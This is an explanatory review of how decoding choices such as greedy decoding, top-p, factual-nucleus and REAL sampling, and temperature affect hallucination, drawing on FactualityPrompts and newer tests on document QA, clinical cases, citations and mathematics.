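Models often write without a source, which leaves the decoder with only the model's own probabilities. In *Factuality Enhanced Language Models for Open-Ended Text Generation*, Lee, Ping and colleagues (2022) measured how much narrowing the choice of words helps in this case. They used older base models trained only to predict text, but later researchers have reused both their test and their decoding method.

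### The FactualityPrompts test

The test, FactualityPrompts, consists of 8,000 true and 8,000 false opening sentences of about ten tokens each. They come from FEVER, a fact-checking collection whose annotators reworded or altered sentences from Wikipedia. A model continues each opening for up to 150 tokens. The researchers then discard sentences that contain no names, use "I" or "we", or ask a question, because these rarely state a checkable fact.

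The first measure is the named-entity error. A standard program finds the named entities in the continuation, such as people, places and dates, and looks for them in the Wikipedia article on the subject:

$$\text{entity error} = \frac{\text{named entities absent from the article}}{\text{all named entities in the continuation}}$$

Partial matches count, so "Obama" matches "Barack Hussein Obama II". The second measure, the entailment ratio, is the share of continuations that follow logically from the article. A program retrieves the sentences closest to the continuation, and another model checks whether they imply it. If the sentences neither support nor contradict the continuation, it counts as unsupported.

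To validate the measures, people checked 200 continuations against Wikipedia. One expert's labels correlated at 0.81 with the entailment ratio and −0.77 with the entity error. For a majority vote of the expert and two crowd workers, the correlations were only 0.47 and −0.46. The expert was one of the paper's authors, so the stronger correlations are probably somewhat inflated.

Lee and colleagues measured diversity by generating ten continuations of each prompt and taking the share of four-token runs that were distinct. Greedy decoding produces the same text all ten times, so its score cannot exceed 0.10. Repetition is the share of continuations that end in a loop. The table shows the results on true prompts for the two largest models.

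| Parameters | Decoding | Entity error | Entailed | Diversity | Repetition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8.3 billion | Top-p, $p=0.9$ | 40.6% | 7.1% | 0.90 | 0.11% |
| 8.3 billion | Greedy | 28.1% | 22.8% | 0.07 | 19.41% |
| 530 billion | Top-p, $p=0.9$ | 33.3% | 11.8% | 0.90 | 0.13% |
| 530 billion | Greedy | 20.9% | 31.9% | 0.08 | 15.88% |

In the largest model, greedy decoding removed more than a third of the entity errors. The choice of decoder mattered more than model size here, since the smaller model made fewer errors with greedy decoding than a model 64 times larger made with top-p.

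Some of this advantage comes from repetition, since repeating a true sentence adds no entity error. For example, after the prompt "Cara Delevingne had a role in a film", the 530-billion-parameter model with greedy decoding repeated the sentence. But repetition is probably not the main explanation, because the share of greedy continuations that looped fell from 59% for the smallest model to 16% for the largest, while greedy decoding's advantage in entity error shrank only from 15 points to 12.

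About a fifth of the entities in the largest model's greedy text were still missing from the article. Lee and colleagues found that the model commonly confused similar entities, for example crediting the novel behind the film *The Best of Me* to Gayle Forman instead of Nicholas Sparks. It also commonly invented facts, such as that Samuel Witwer's father was a Lutheran minister. The usual cutoffs would have kept these words too.

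Greedy decoding also tends to continue a false premise. Given the prompt "Cancer can be prevented by drinking too much alcohol", the largest model added that eating too much red meat, sugar or fat would also prevent it. On false prompts, the entity error was 28.0% with greedy decoding and 40.5% with top-p.

### Factual-nucleus sampling

Lee and colleagues wanted most of greedy decoding's accuracy without its loops. They reasoned that randomness does more harm late in a sentence than early. "Samuel Witwer's father is" contains no error yet, and the words that follow decide whether the sentence is true. Their method, factual-nucleus sampling, is top-p sampling with a threshold that falls as the sentence proceeds:

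$$p_t = \max\left(\omega,\; p\,\lambda^{\,t-1}\right)$$

Here $t$ is the token's position in the sentence, $\lambda$ sets how fast the threshold falls, and $\omega$ is the threshold's floor. $t$ returns to 1 after each full stop. With $p=0.9$, $\lambda=0.9$ and $\omega=0.3$, the threshold reaches the floor at the twelfth token.

| Token | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 9 | 12 and later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
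| $p_t$ | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.73 | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.53 | 0.39 | 0.30 |

If each word is one token, the token after "The capital of Australia is" is the sixth. Canberra's probability of 0.62 exceeds the threshold of 0.53, so the rule keeps only Canberra and removes Sydney. If the two probabilities were swapped, it would keep only Sydney.

With the floor at 0.3, the rule is equivalent to greedy decoding unless every token has a probability below 0.3. Even ordinary settings can be close to greedy decoding at many steps. *Decoding Methods for Neural Narrative Generation* (2020) found that top-p often kept only one token, even at higher values of $p$.

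Lee and colleagues tested each part of the method on their 1.3-billion-parameter model. The results below are for true prompts, with $p=0.9$ and $\lambda=0.9$ in the tests where the threshold decreases.

| Decoding | Entity error | Entailed | Diversity | Repetition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-p, constant threshold | 52.4% | 2.9% | 0.88 | 0.2% |
| Falling threshold only | 41.1% | 10.8% | 0.43 | 30.7% |
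| With reset at each sentence | 41.5% | 10.3% | 0.52 | 10.3% |
| With reset and floor of 0.3 | 42.1% | 10.1% | 0.55 | 7.1% |
| With reset and floor of 0.7 | 46.2% | 5.0% | 0.78 | 1.2% |
| Greedy | 39.9% | 12.9% | 0.05 | 33.1% |

Without a reset at the start of each sentence, the threshold soon becomes so low that the text loops almost as often as under greedy decoding. The reset restores a wide choice of words, which removes two thirds of those loops and reduces accuracy only slightly.

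With a floor of 0.3, the method achieves 82% of greedy decoding's reduction in entity error and loses 40% of the extra diversity that top-p has over greedy. With a floor of 0.7, it achieves half of the reduction and loses 12% of that diversity. The first half of the reduction therefore removes much less diversity than the second half.

A lower constant threshold would also reduce both errors and diversity. A better decoder has to be more accurate at the same diversity, and *Understanding the Quality-Diversity Trade-off in Diffusion Language Models* (2025) notes that testing this requires comparisons over a range of settings, not at one point. Lee and colleagues made this comparison using constant thresholds from 0.3 to 0.9. Factual-nucleus sampling had a lower entity error at every level of diversity, so it improved the trade-off on this model.

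### Whether the facts come late

The comparison with constant thresholds supports the idea that position matters, but not necessarily for the reason Lee and colleagues give. Different opening words send a sentence in different directions, so a little randomness at the start produces many distinct texts. Factual-nucleus sampling could outperform constant thresholds because it allows randomness where it adds the most variety, even if errors were spread evenly through the sentence.

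They also tested the premise by training the same model further on Wikipedia while ignoring its prediction errors in the first half of each sentence, so that training focused on the second half. On its own, this did not reduce entity error with top-p, which was 56.2%, compared with 55.9% after ordinary training on Wikipedia. It helped only when they also put the article's title before every sentence, where it lowered the error from 34.4% to 31.6%. Learning the end of a sentence such as "He was a senator from Illinois" is of little use if the text doesn't show who "he" is.

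In many sentences, the fact comes early. In "In 1927 Australia's parliament moved to Canberra", the year is the second word, where the threshold is still 0.81. A model that answers a question with only a city's name chooses it at the first token, where a threshold of 0.9 would still allow Sydney. The reset can also occur in the wrong place, because a rule based on full stops would treat the one in "Dr." as the end of a sentence and widen the choice just before a surname.

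Chang, Peng and colleagues add in *REAL Sampling* that the assumption may fail in some other languages and in computer code. When they retested factual-nucleus sampling on Pythia 6.9B, an open base model, the method beat ordinary top-p only at the low-diversity end of the range, whereas Lee and colleagues had found an improvement at every level of diversity.

### Weaknesses of the measures

The entity error counts a true name as an error if the Wikipedia article doesn't mention it. For example, a continuation about a scientist might correctly name her school, and the name would still be counted as an error. Wider sampling probably produces more of these unusual details, so the entity error likely overstates the harm wider sampling does.

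Entity error can also miss false statements. "Sydney replaced Canberra as the capital in 1927" is false, but both cities and the year appear in the article on Canberra, so the sentence has an entity error of zero. The entailment ratio would probably catch this case, but it treats a true statement that the article omits the same as a false one. The people who validated the measures also looked for support in Wikipedia, so their labels have the same limitation.

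Newer automatic checkers look up each claim separately, but they are still unreliable, so small differences between decoders on tests that use them deserve little weight. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024) report in *Factuality of Large Language Models* that GPT-4 with Google search reached an F1 score of 0.63 at identifying false claims. F1 combines precision and recall, and a perfect checker would score 1.

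### Switching on entropy

Position may be a crude guide to where facts occur, so a decoder could use the model's uncertainty instead. In *The Dawn After the Dark*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2024) tried the simplest version, greedy-nucleus sampling, which picks the most probable token when the entropy is at or below a threshold and uses top-p sampling when it is higher.

They tested it on Llama 2-Chat 7B, a model trained for conversation, using questions from five fields. GPT-4 extracted the factual statements from each response and judged whether they were true. The table gives the average share of false statements per response.

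| Decoding | Biomedicine | Finance | Science | Education | Open domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 26.7% | 24.6% | 14.1% | 27.7% | 33.2% |
| Top-p | 34.5% | 21.3% | 13.1% | 25.5% | 30.7% |
| Greedy-nucleus | 25.8% | 25.5% | 14.3% | 28.8% | 36.2% |
| Factual-nucleus | 29.1% | 24.5% | 11.3% | 26.6% | 32.2% |

No method is best in all five fields. All four average between 24.7% and 26.1%, and top-p beats greedy decoding in every field except biomedicine. (Elsewhere the paper gives 15.1% for top-p in science, which would put it behind greedy decoding there too.) The results may be so close partly because Li and colleagues kept only questions that ChatGPT answered inconsistently, and a cutoff can do little when a model hasn't learned the answer.

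The direction of the switch is also doubtful, because it widens the choice at high-entropy steps, where Snel and Oh found that fabrications tend to begin. In the open domain, greedy-nucleus sampling produced the highest share of false statements of the four methods. Li and colleagues say that the results depend heavily on the chosen thresholds. They did not measure diversity, so the experiment can't show whether either method improves the trade-off.

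### Extrapolating to an infinitely large model

Entropy alone can't distinguish a model that lacks knowledge from one that has many acceptable words to choose from. Chang and colleagues give the examples "The screenwriter of The Matrix is" and "I like to go hiking." A model may be equally uncertain about the next word in both, but only the first has a small set of right answers. Their method, REAL sampling, distinguishes these cases by estimating how uncertain an infinitely large model would be.

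Chang and colleagues used models from the Pythia family with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, all trained on the same text. As size increases, entropy tends to fall where the answer is a fact that larger models know better, and to stay level where the choice is free. The researchers fitted a curve to the entropies and extended it to infinite size. Running all of these models at every step would be slow, so they trained a model with 70 million parameters to predict the curve from the text so far. The top-p threshold is then

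$$p_c = \exp\left(-\frac{e - e_\infty}{T}\right),$$

where $e$ is the predicted entropy of the model that writes the text, $e_\infty$ the predicted entropy at infinite size, and $T$ a setting that raises or lowers all the thresholds together.

Suppose $e$ is 2.5 in both examples and $T=2$. *The Matrix* has two screenwriters, so $e_\infty$ should be about 0.7, which gives a threshold of 0.41. If $e_\infty$ is 2.3 for the sentence after the hiking remark, the threshold is 0.90.

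The formula comes with a guarantee for $T=1$. Suppose the right tokens together have probability $g$, are in the right proportions to each other, and all rank above the wrong ones. A wrong token is then more surprising than the right tokens are on average. This makes the model's entropy at least $e_\infty - \ln g$, and therefore

$$\exp\left(-(e-e_\infty)\right) \le g.$$

The threshold never exceeds the probability held by the right tokens, so the cutoff removes every wrong one.

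The guarantee depends on exact predictions and on the right answer ranking first, which it doesn't when there is a common misconception. Facts that no model in the family has learned are also a problem, because the entropy of the next word may stay level as model size increases, just as it does when the choice of word is free.

Chang and colleagues compared REAL sampling with 13 other methods on FactualityPrompts, using Pythia 6.9B and a range of settings for each method. They combined entity error and entailment into one score for factuality, and distinct word pairs and repetition into another for diversity. In their main comparison, REAL sampling produced more factual text than top-p and five entropy-based rules, including eta-sampling and locally typical sampling, at every level of diversity. The gain was usually larger at low diversity. REAL sampling also improved results on two other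 7-billion-parameter models, although its predictor was trained only with Pythia. It increased decoding time by about 11%.

The extrapolation proved necessary. The results were much worse when the researchers based the threshold only on the model's measured entropy, narrowing the choice of words wherever the distribution was flat. Greedy-nucleus sampling widens the choice at those steps instead, and it did no better than ordinary methods in the tests by Li and colleagues. Raw entropy therefore seems to be a poor guide to when to narrow or widen the choice.

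Human readers also compared single sentences written after 100 true prompts, at settings with similar diversity.

| Comparison | More factual | Tie | Less factual |
|---|---|---|---|
| REAL against top-p | 26.0% | 53.5% | 20.5% |
| Contrastive decoding against top-p | 31.0% | 49.5% | 19.5% |
| Both combined against top-p | 35.5% | 43.0% | 21.5% |

Contrastive decoding favours tokens to which a large model assigns a much higher probability than a small one does. In readers' ratings, only the combination of contrastive decoding and REAL sampling was significantly more factual than top-p. In the automatic tests, the combination was also more factual than greedy decoding and more diverse than top-p at 0.5. Readers preferred REAL sampling alone to top-p for overall quality, by 29.5% to 17%, but its advantage in factuality could be due to chance. The two readers of each text agreed only moderately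 about factuality, with a correlation of 0.37.

Automatic measures give fairly good evidence that REAL sampling improves the trade-off, and human judgements give weaker evidence. In a test of whether REAL sampling harms stories, GPT-3.5 preferred its endings to those from top-p sampling 52.6% of the time, but top-p was set to 0.5, which is already strict.

### Signals from the model's layers

A language model processes text in a series of layers, and researchers can convert the state after any layer into next-token probabilities. In *Odysseus Navigates the Sirens' Song*, Luo, Song and colleagues (2025) propose Dynamic Focus Decoding, which uses the differences between layers to set the temperature. They argue that the early layers settle grammatical words, while facts emerge in the later ones.

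The signal is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another, between the final layer and each earlier one:

$$K_t = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{i=1}^{N-1} \mathrm{KL}\left(p^{(N)} \,\|\, p^{(i)}\right)$$

The sum covers only tokens with at least a tenth of the top token's probability. The temperature at each step is then $T_t = T_0 \cdot 2^{-K_t/\sigma}$, with $T_0$ chosen so that the average $K_t$ gives a temperature of 1. If the average is 8 and $\sigma$ is 4, a step with $K_t=10$ gets a temperature of 0.71 and one with $K_t=6$ gets 1.41.

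Luo and colleagues added this to four sampling methods on Llama-3.1-8B, all at temperature 1. The results for top-p at 0.9 are typical. Accuracy is the share of answers that are true and informative on TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions), the share that are correct on StrategyQA (questions that need several steps of reasoning), and the share of claims that are supported when the model continues news articles. Diversity is the percentage of distinct words.

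| Test | Accuracy, top-p | Accuracy, with dynamic focus | Diversity, top-p | Diversity, with dynamic focus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 40.3 | 44.2 | 72.2 | 77.6 |
| StrategyQA | 65.4 | 68.6 | 51.7 | 52.8 |
| News articles | 52.0 | 53.7 | 54.5 | 55.4 |

Accuracy and diversity both rose, which a stricter or looser setting alone shouldn't achieve. On TruthfulQA, accuracy also rose for plain sampling at temperatures of 0.8 and 1.2. But Luo and colleagues tuned $\sigma$ on separate validation questions, while each ordinary method in the main comparison had one fixed setting. Their results also don't show how the method compares with sampling at much lower temperatures, which people often use for factual work.

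There is reason to doubt that the signal really measures reliance on facts. *PruneCD* (2025) examined an early layer's output in the instruction-following version of the same model and found an average entropy of 11.75. A perfectly even distribution over its roughly 128,000 tokens would have an entropy of 11.76. The divergence from an even distribution is simply

$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, \text{even}) = \ln|V| - H(p),$$

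where $|V|$ is the size of the vocabulary and $H(p)$ the entropy of the final layer. If the early layers are this flat, much of $K_t$ is just the model's confidence. An example from Luo and colleagues fits this explanation. At the lowest layer, the divergence was 10.9 for "Isaac" in "Sir Isaac Newton" but also 10.8 for "of" in "laws of motion", which is highly predictable and hardly a fact.

The method may therefore mostly lower the temperature where the model is already confident and raise it where the model is unsure. That could remove some errors about well-known facts but make guesses about unknown ones more random. When Luo and colleagues prioritised the lower half of the layers, StrategyQA accuracy with top-p was 67.7%, compared with 65.8% for the upper half. Most of the gain came from the lower layers, where confidence should dominate the signal.

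DoLa, an earlier method, re-ranks tokens by comparing the model's final layer with an earlier one and favouring tokens whose probability rises between them. This can move the right answer above a more probable wrong one. Wang and colleagues report that DoLa adds only 1% to 8% to decoding time but cannot correct false information that the model learned in training.

In the StrategyQA test by Luo and colleagues, adding DoLa to top-p raised accuracy from 65.4% to 66.7% but substantially reduced variety, with the percentage of distinct word pairs falling from 74.1 to 66.9. Dynamic focus alone did better on both measures. *PruneCD* argues that contrasting the final layer with one whose word probabilities are almost flat gives little guidance, and instead compares the full model with a copy that has eight middle layers removed. *Attention-Guided Layer Selection for Contrastive Decoding in Large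 Language Models* (2026) uses the model's attention to choose the comparison layer. It matches or beats DoLa on two tests of factuality, but leaves free-form writing to future work.

### Learned decoders and further training

Other researchers let a program learn the decoding settings. *Learning Adaptive LLM Decoding* (2026) trains a small add-on to choose a sampling strategy. The only training signal is whether the final answers to mathematics and coding tasks are correct. *Adaptive Decoding via Test-Time Policy Learning for Self-Improving Generation* (2026) uses a learned policy to adjust the temperature during generation, and this outperformed greedy decoding on two small models. These methods need a reliable score to learn from, which open-ended factual writing lacks. *FLEET* (2026) notes that results with adaptive temperature depend on the task and may not generalise.

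Changing the model can do more than changing the decoder. *Improving Diversity in Language Models* (2025) recommends first training a model to cover a wide range of good outputs, then lowering the temperature to make it more precise. Lee and colleagues trained for factual accuracy. After further training on ordinary Wikipedia text, their 1.3-billion-parameter model had an entity error of 52.5% with top-p. Adding the article's title before each sentence of the training text reduced the error to 34.4%, a larger improvement than greedy decoding achieved on the original model, while diversity fell only from 0.88 to 0.84.

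For the 530-billion-parameter model, Lee and colleagues combined the titles with training on the second half of each sentence. With top-p at 0.9, this lowered the entity error from 33.3% to 18.3% and diversity from 0.90 to 0.68. The original model with greedy decoding had a higher entity error (20.9%) and much lower diversity (0.08), although more of its continuations followed from the article (31.9% against 19.3%). Adding factual-nucleus sampling to the retrained model reduced the entity error to 14.5%, but diversity fell by about half, to 0.33.

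## Tests on recent models at everyday settings

The clearest reductions in fabrication came from base models continuing an opening sentence. Most people now use models that, after a first pass on raw text, were trained to follow instructions (post-training). They ask these models specific questions, usually at temperatures between 0 and 1. Under these conditions, changing the temperature has little effect on how often models hallucinate, and the usual cutoffs rarely change how many questions they answer correctly.

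### Questions about supplied documents

The largest experiment, Roig's *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026), tested 35 open models with between 1 billion and 480 billion parameters. A program filled a database with invented facts and used templates to turn them into documents, so Roig knew the right answer to every question and did not need human raters or a second model to score the responses. Each question came with 32,000, 128,000 or 200,000 tokens of documents, although only 26 models could handle the middle length and 11 the longest. Each model answered at temperatures of 0, 0.4, 0.7 and 1, with eight runs at each.

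Some questions had no answer because they were about something that none of the documents mentioned, or about a detail that a particular document left out. The fabrication rate is the share of these questions that a model answered anyway.

Roig then took 90 combinations of model, document length and hardware and counted how often temperature 0 gave the best result.

| Measure | Temperature 0 best | A higher temperature best |
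|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 54 (60%) | 36 (40%) |
| Finding a fact in one document | 42 (47%) | 48 (53%) |
| Combining facts from several documents | 51 (57%) | 39 (43%) |
| Least fabrication | 42 (47%) | 48 (53%) |

The table only weakly supports Roig's conclusion that setting the temperature to 0 can increase hallucination for most models. One of the three higher temperatures gave the least fabrication in 53% of the combinations, which is close to even. If temperature made no difference, each of the four settings would give the least fabrication in about a quarter of the combinations, so the higher three would together account for about 75%. Temperature 0 gave the least in 47%. Unless nearly all of the other 48 combinations favoured the same temperature, 0 was the best setting more often than any other.

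The differences between temperatures were small. At 32,000 tokens, a model's overall accuracy typically differed by about two percentage points between its best and worst temperature. Roig also gives each model's fabrication rate at the setting with the best overall accuracy and at the setting with the least fabrication. At 32,000 tokens, these two rates differ by less than a point in 28 of the 35 models and by 3.5 points at most. Some of this variation is noise, since one large Qwen3 model at temperature 0 fabricated answers to 24.0% of the unanswerable questions on one server and 21.6% on another with the same type of chip.

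A few models did fabricate less at low temperatures. For DeepSeek V3.1 with 128,000 tokens of documents, the fabrication rate rose from 7.7% at temperature 0 to 9.8% at temperature 1. The lower temperature gives a real reduction if the result holds up, but a small one compared with the effects of the choice of model and the length of the documents. Each model's lowest fabrication rate at 32,000 tokens ranged from 1.2% for GLM 4.5 to 78.3% for Granite 4.0 H Tiny, with a median of about 25%. GLM 4.6's rate rose from 7.0% at 32,000 tokens to 69.5% at 200,000.

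Models that are about equally good at finding facts in documents can differ widely in how often they fabricate answers. Llama 3.1 70B and GLM 4.5 Air scored 90.2% and 91.5% at finding facts that the documents did contain, but Llama fabricated answers to 49.5% of the unanswerable questions and GLM to 3.4%. Roig suspects that some developers train their models specifically to resist fabrication.

Roig, who works for the company Kamiwaza AI, devised the test there. When the paper appeared, nobody had reproduced the findings with another method. All the documents were in English, and the test included no closed commercial models.

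### Endless responses at temperature 0

Temperature had a much clearer effect on how often a response failed to end. Roig counted the responses that reached the maximum length, which usually meant the model was repeating itself. This rarely happened when the documents totalled 32,000 tokens, but it was common in some models when they were longer. The table gives the percentage of these responses.

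| Model | Document tokens | Temperature 0 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 128,000 | 14.05 | 10.64 | 6.34 | 2.05 |
| Qwen3 4B | 200,000 | 13.29 | 12.41 | 11.10 | 8.44 |
| Qwen3 Next 80B | 200,000 | 4.80 | 4.21 | 3.00 | 1.82 |
| GLM 4.6 | 200,000 | 4.64 | 3.79 | 2.15 | 0.14 |
| GLM 4.7 | 200,000 | 2.59 | 1.57 | 0.34 | 0.05 |

GLM 4.7 has the largest ratio, with endless responses about 48 times as common at temperature 0 as at temperature 1, mainly because its rate at temperature 1 is close to zero. The Llama 3.1 8B result matters more in practice, since about one question in seven got no usable answer at temperature 0.

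Greedy decoding can't escape a loop once the repeated phrase has become the most probable continuation, whereas sampling will eventually pick something else. Google's *Gemini 3 Developer Guide* warns that a temperature below the default of 1.0 may cause looping or worse performance, particularly in complex mathematics and reasoning. A user who lowers the temperature to improve accuracy may get more endless responses, although these aren't hallucinations.

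### Errors that the prompt makes probable

Sometimes the prompt contains the false information. Omar, Sorin and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-model assurance analysis showing large language models are highly vulnerable*, planted one invented detail in each of 300 simulated clinical cases, which physicians had checked. The detail was a laboratory test, a physical or radiological sign, or a medical condition. Six models produced 5,400 responses. A response counted as a hallucination if it elaborated on the invented detail.

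A prompt designed to reduce hallucinations lowered the average rate from 66% to 44%. For GPT-4o, the best of the six models, the rate fell from 53% to 23%. Setting the temperature to 0 did not significantly improve on the default settings.

This is to be expected from the way decoding works. If a case mentions a disease, a discussion of that disease is a probable continuation, whether or not the disease exists. The invented name is among the most probable tokens, and a lower temperature makes it more probable still. A warning in the prompt instead changes the probabilities that temperature acts on, so continuations such as "I am not aware of this condition" can become the most probable.

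A smaller test shows much the same pattern in résumé writing. In *Grounded Optimization*, Indukuri and Agrawal (2026) had models rewrite 25 synthetic résumés to suit a job advertisement. They then used programs to check for claims that the original didn't support, such as experience with a technology released after the person had left the job. GPT-4.1-nano averaged 2.48 such errors per résumé at temperature 0, 2.12 at 0.3, 1.72 at 0.7 and 1.80 at 1.0.

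These results do not show that a higher temperature makes résumés more truthful, because the 95% confidence interval at temperature 0, which extends 1.5 errors in each direction, is wider than any of the differences between temperatures. At temperature 0, 55 of the 62 errors were references to a cloud-computing provider that the original role had not mentioned, which Indukuri and Agrawal attribute to the wording of the advertisements. When the prompt included explicit rules against changing or inventing details, no errors were detected at temperature 0.

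### Obscure facts with citations

Models also hallucinate when a prompt is accurate but the question is hard. For *HALLUHARD*, Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) wrote or collected 950 questions about legal cases, research papers, medical guidelines and computer code. Another model added two follow-up questions to each, making three turns per conversation. On the first three subjects, the tested model had to cite a source for every factual claim.

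A judging system looked up the cited sources, including the full text of papers when available. It counted a claim as a hallucination if the source did not exist as cited or did not fully support the claim. For code, it counted the whole response as a hallucination if any part used a package or function that does not exist. On a sample of about 120 claims, the system agreed with human annotators 97.0% of the time on whether the reference was real and 87.9% on whether it supported the claim.

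The researchers ran most models at temperature 0 and then repeated the test with two of them at higher temperatures. The table gives the percentage of hallucinations.

| Model | Temperature | Legal cases | Research questions | Medical guidelines | Code | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7, with reasoning | 0 | 67.7 | 90.7 | 90.9 | 59.2 | 77.1 |
| GLM-4.7, with reasoning | 0.6 | 64.6 | 92.0 | 91.7 | 60.3 | 77.2 |
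| GLM-4.7, with reasoning | 1 | 69.4 | 92.1 | 90.8 | 57.5 | 77.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0 | 44.8 | 84.0 | 85.6 | 25.7 | 60.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1 | 46.1 | 82.2 | 84.7 | 25.2 | 59.6 |

The average rose by 0.4 points in one model and fell by 0.4 points in the other. Results for individual subjects moved by up to 4.8 points, in no consistent direction. Each figure for law, research and medicine comes from only 100 conversations, and errors within a conversation tend to occur together, so shifts of this size may well be due to chance.

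Other changes had much larger effects. Letting Claude Opus 4.5 search the web cut its average from 60.0% to 30.2%. On the legal questions, GPT-5.2 hallucinated in 46.4% of its claims without reasoning and 25.7% at its highest reasoning setting.

The test may have been too hard to detect an effect in research and medicine. With about 90% of claims failing, there were few questions on which a better decoder could make a difference. This explanation is less convincing for Claude's code, where three quarters of the responses contained no hallucination, so the rate had plenty of room to rise at temperature 1.

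A second experiment may explain why temperature matters so little. Fan and colleagues asked models 350 short questions, some about real but obscure artworks and papers and some about invented ones. Models abstained more often when the item was invented and tended to do poorly when it was obscure. They suggest that an obscure item leaves some traces in the training data, which give a guess a small chance of being right. If the model hasn't learned the answer, a lower temperature only changes which guess it makes, as with the unknown birthday in the theoretical examples.

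### Cutoffs on mathematics and multiple choice

All of these tests varied the temperature, and none compared cutoffs. La Rosa tested 13 open models with 1.7 billion to 12 billion parameters at different temperatures. The questions came from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions with ten options. The models explained their reasoning before answering.

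Every model ran at temperatures of 0.7, 1.0 and 1.3. Ten of them also ran with top-p at 0.95, top-k at 40, min-p at 0.05 and top-nσ at 1. The questions, prompts, software and length limits were the same throughout. Keeping the software the same matters because different software can change a model's scores, even with greedy decoding, according to work La Rosa cites.

At a temperature of 1.3, seven of the 13 models lost at most 10 points of accuracy on the multiple-choice questions, and the other six lost 17 to 38 points. The table shows how much the four cutoffs improved on plain sampling. The upper bound is the largest gain consistent with the data at 95% confidence.

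| Models | Temperature | Comparisons | Largest gain | Upper bound | Gains clearly above zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six that kept their accuracy | 0.7 and 1.0 | 96 | 3.3 points | 9.0 points | 1 |
| The same six | 1.3 | 48 | 9.0 points | not computed | 13 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.7 and 1.0 | 16 | 11.2 points | 16.8 points | 6 |
| Three others that lost accuracy | 0.7 and 1.0 | 48 | 8.0 points | 18.0 points | 2 |
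| The same three | 1.3 | 24 | 21.3 points | 32.7 points | 20 |

In the six models that kept their accuracy, no cutoff improved on plain sampling at temperature 0.7 or 1.0. One gain out of 96 was clearly above zero, but we would expect a few by chance. Llama-3.1-8B was the only model to lose much accuracy by temperature 1.0. It lost about 8 points on the multiple-choice questions, and min-p and top-nσ each gained about 11 points there.

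At a temperature of 1.3, every cutoff helped the models that had lost accuracy. The best cutoff for each model and task restored accuracy to within six points of its level at 0.7. But La Rosa chose the best cutoff after seeing the results, so a user who picked one in advance would probably recover somewhat less accuracy.

The models lost correct answers mainly because more responses reached the length limit or contained no readable answer. The share of such multiple-choice responses rose by 26 to 78 percentage points in the six affected models as the temperature rose from 0.7 to 1.3, while the share with a wrong answer stayed level or fell. La Rosa had Claude Fable 5.1 label a sample of 152 responses from four models without telling it which model or temperature had produced them. Among the sampled Llama-3.1 responses that reached the limit, it labelled all those at 1.3 as degenerate text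 and all those at 0.7 as coherent reasoning that had run out of space.

The cutoffs therefore kept the text coherent, as designed, but a benchmark can make this look like a gain in factual accuracy. On the mathematics problems, the scoring program took the last number in a response if it found no properly stated answer, so it usually marked gibberish containing a number as wrong. When a paper reports that a cutoff improves accuracy on GSM8K at temperatures of 1.5 or more, the improvement may come from keeping the text coherent.

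With only 50 questions per task, the experiment could easily have missed a useful gain from a cutoff at ordinary temperatures, such as three fewer errors in every 100 answers. The upper bound on the gain is as high as 9 points. The 50 multiple-choice questions were all about business, because the collection is sorted by subject and La Rosa took the first 50. Temperature had a similar effect on three models in a second set drawn from all 14 subjects, but the cutoffs were not tested on that set.

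Mathematics and multiple-choice questions are also imperfect tests of hallucination. Neither requires the model to supply an obscure name or date, and reasoning step by step gives it a chance to notice a mistake. The result is direct evidence that cutoffs don't make models better at reasoning problems at everyday temperatures, but only indirect evidence about fabricated facts, although the temperature tests on clinical cases and obscure citations suggest the same.

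### Why older models gained more from greedy decoding

These results are very different from those of Lee and colleagues in 2022, when greedy decoding removed more than a third of the unsupported names in their largest model's text. The difference in task probably explains much of this. Their models could continue an opening sentence in almost any direction, and a decoder that selects more common words can reduce errors by steering the text towards familiar subjects. A model asked for the date of a particular court ruling has to give the date or abstain, and if it hasn't learned the date, greedy decoding produces its most probable guess.

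Post-training may also leave less for a cutoff to remove, because it tends to concentrate probability on fewer tokens. In a hypothetical case where it shrank the tail of improbable tokens from 2% of the probability at each step to 0.01%, the chance of drawing from the tail at least once in a 200-token answer would fall from 98% to 2%. The same cutoff can therefore matter greatly for one model and make almost no difference to another at the same temperature.

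Some evidence suggests that post-training has effects of this kind. Hermes-3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B share a base model and differ only in their post-training. La Rosa found that Hermes's score on the multiple-choice questions fell 19 points between temperatures 0.7 and 1.3, half as much as Llama's. This shows that the type of post-training matters, but because neither model is a base model, it doesn't show that post-training always makes a model more robust.

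A sharper distribution also isn't necessarily more accurate. Simhi and colleagues found that the instruction-following version of Mistral made its errors with much higher certainty than the base version did. If post-training raises the probability of a wrong answer from 0.5 to 0.9, plain sampling and greedy decoding will produce almost the same errors. Temperature then has little effect, even though the model still hallucinates.

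The 2022 error measure may explain part of the difference, because it probably overstated the harm from wider sampling. The newer tests check answers against known facts or the cited source.

Li and colleagues found small differences between decoders on a chat version of Llama 2, which fits this account reasonably well. Still, nobody has separated the possible causes. That would require testing base and post-trained versions of the same model on both kinds of task, with the same decoders and error measure throughout.

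### Differences between models

The choice of model affects the hallucination rate much more than the choice of temperature does. In the HalluHard test by Fan and colleagues, the average hallucination rate at temperature 0 without web search was 79.5% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 60.0% for Claude Opus 4.5. Raising the temperature of Opus from 0 to 1 changed its average by only 0.4 points.

OpenAI's models, which all ran at their default temperature, differed even more. Without web search, their averages ranged from 53.8% for GPT-5.2 with reasoning to 85.1% for GPT-5 nano.

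A low fabrication rate doesn't by itself make a model useful, because a model that declined every question would never fabricate an answer. But with 32,000 tokens of documents, GLM 4.5 had both the lowest fabrication rate and the highest overall accuracy, 97.4%, of the 35 models that Roig tested.

### Which models still let users choose

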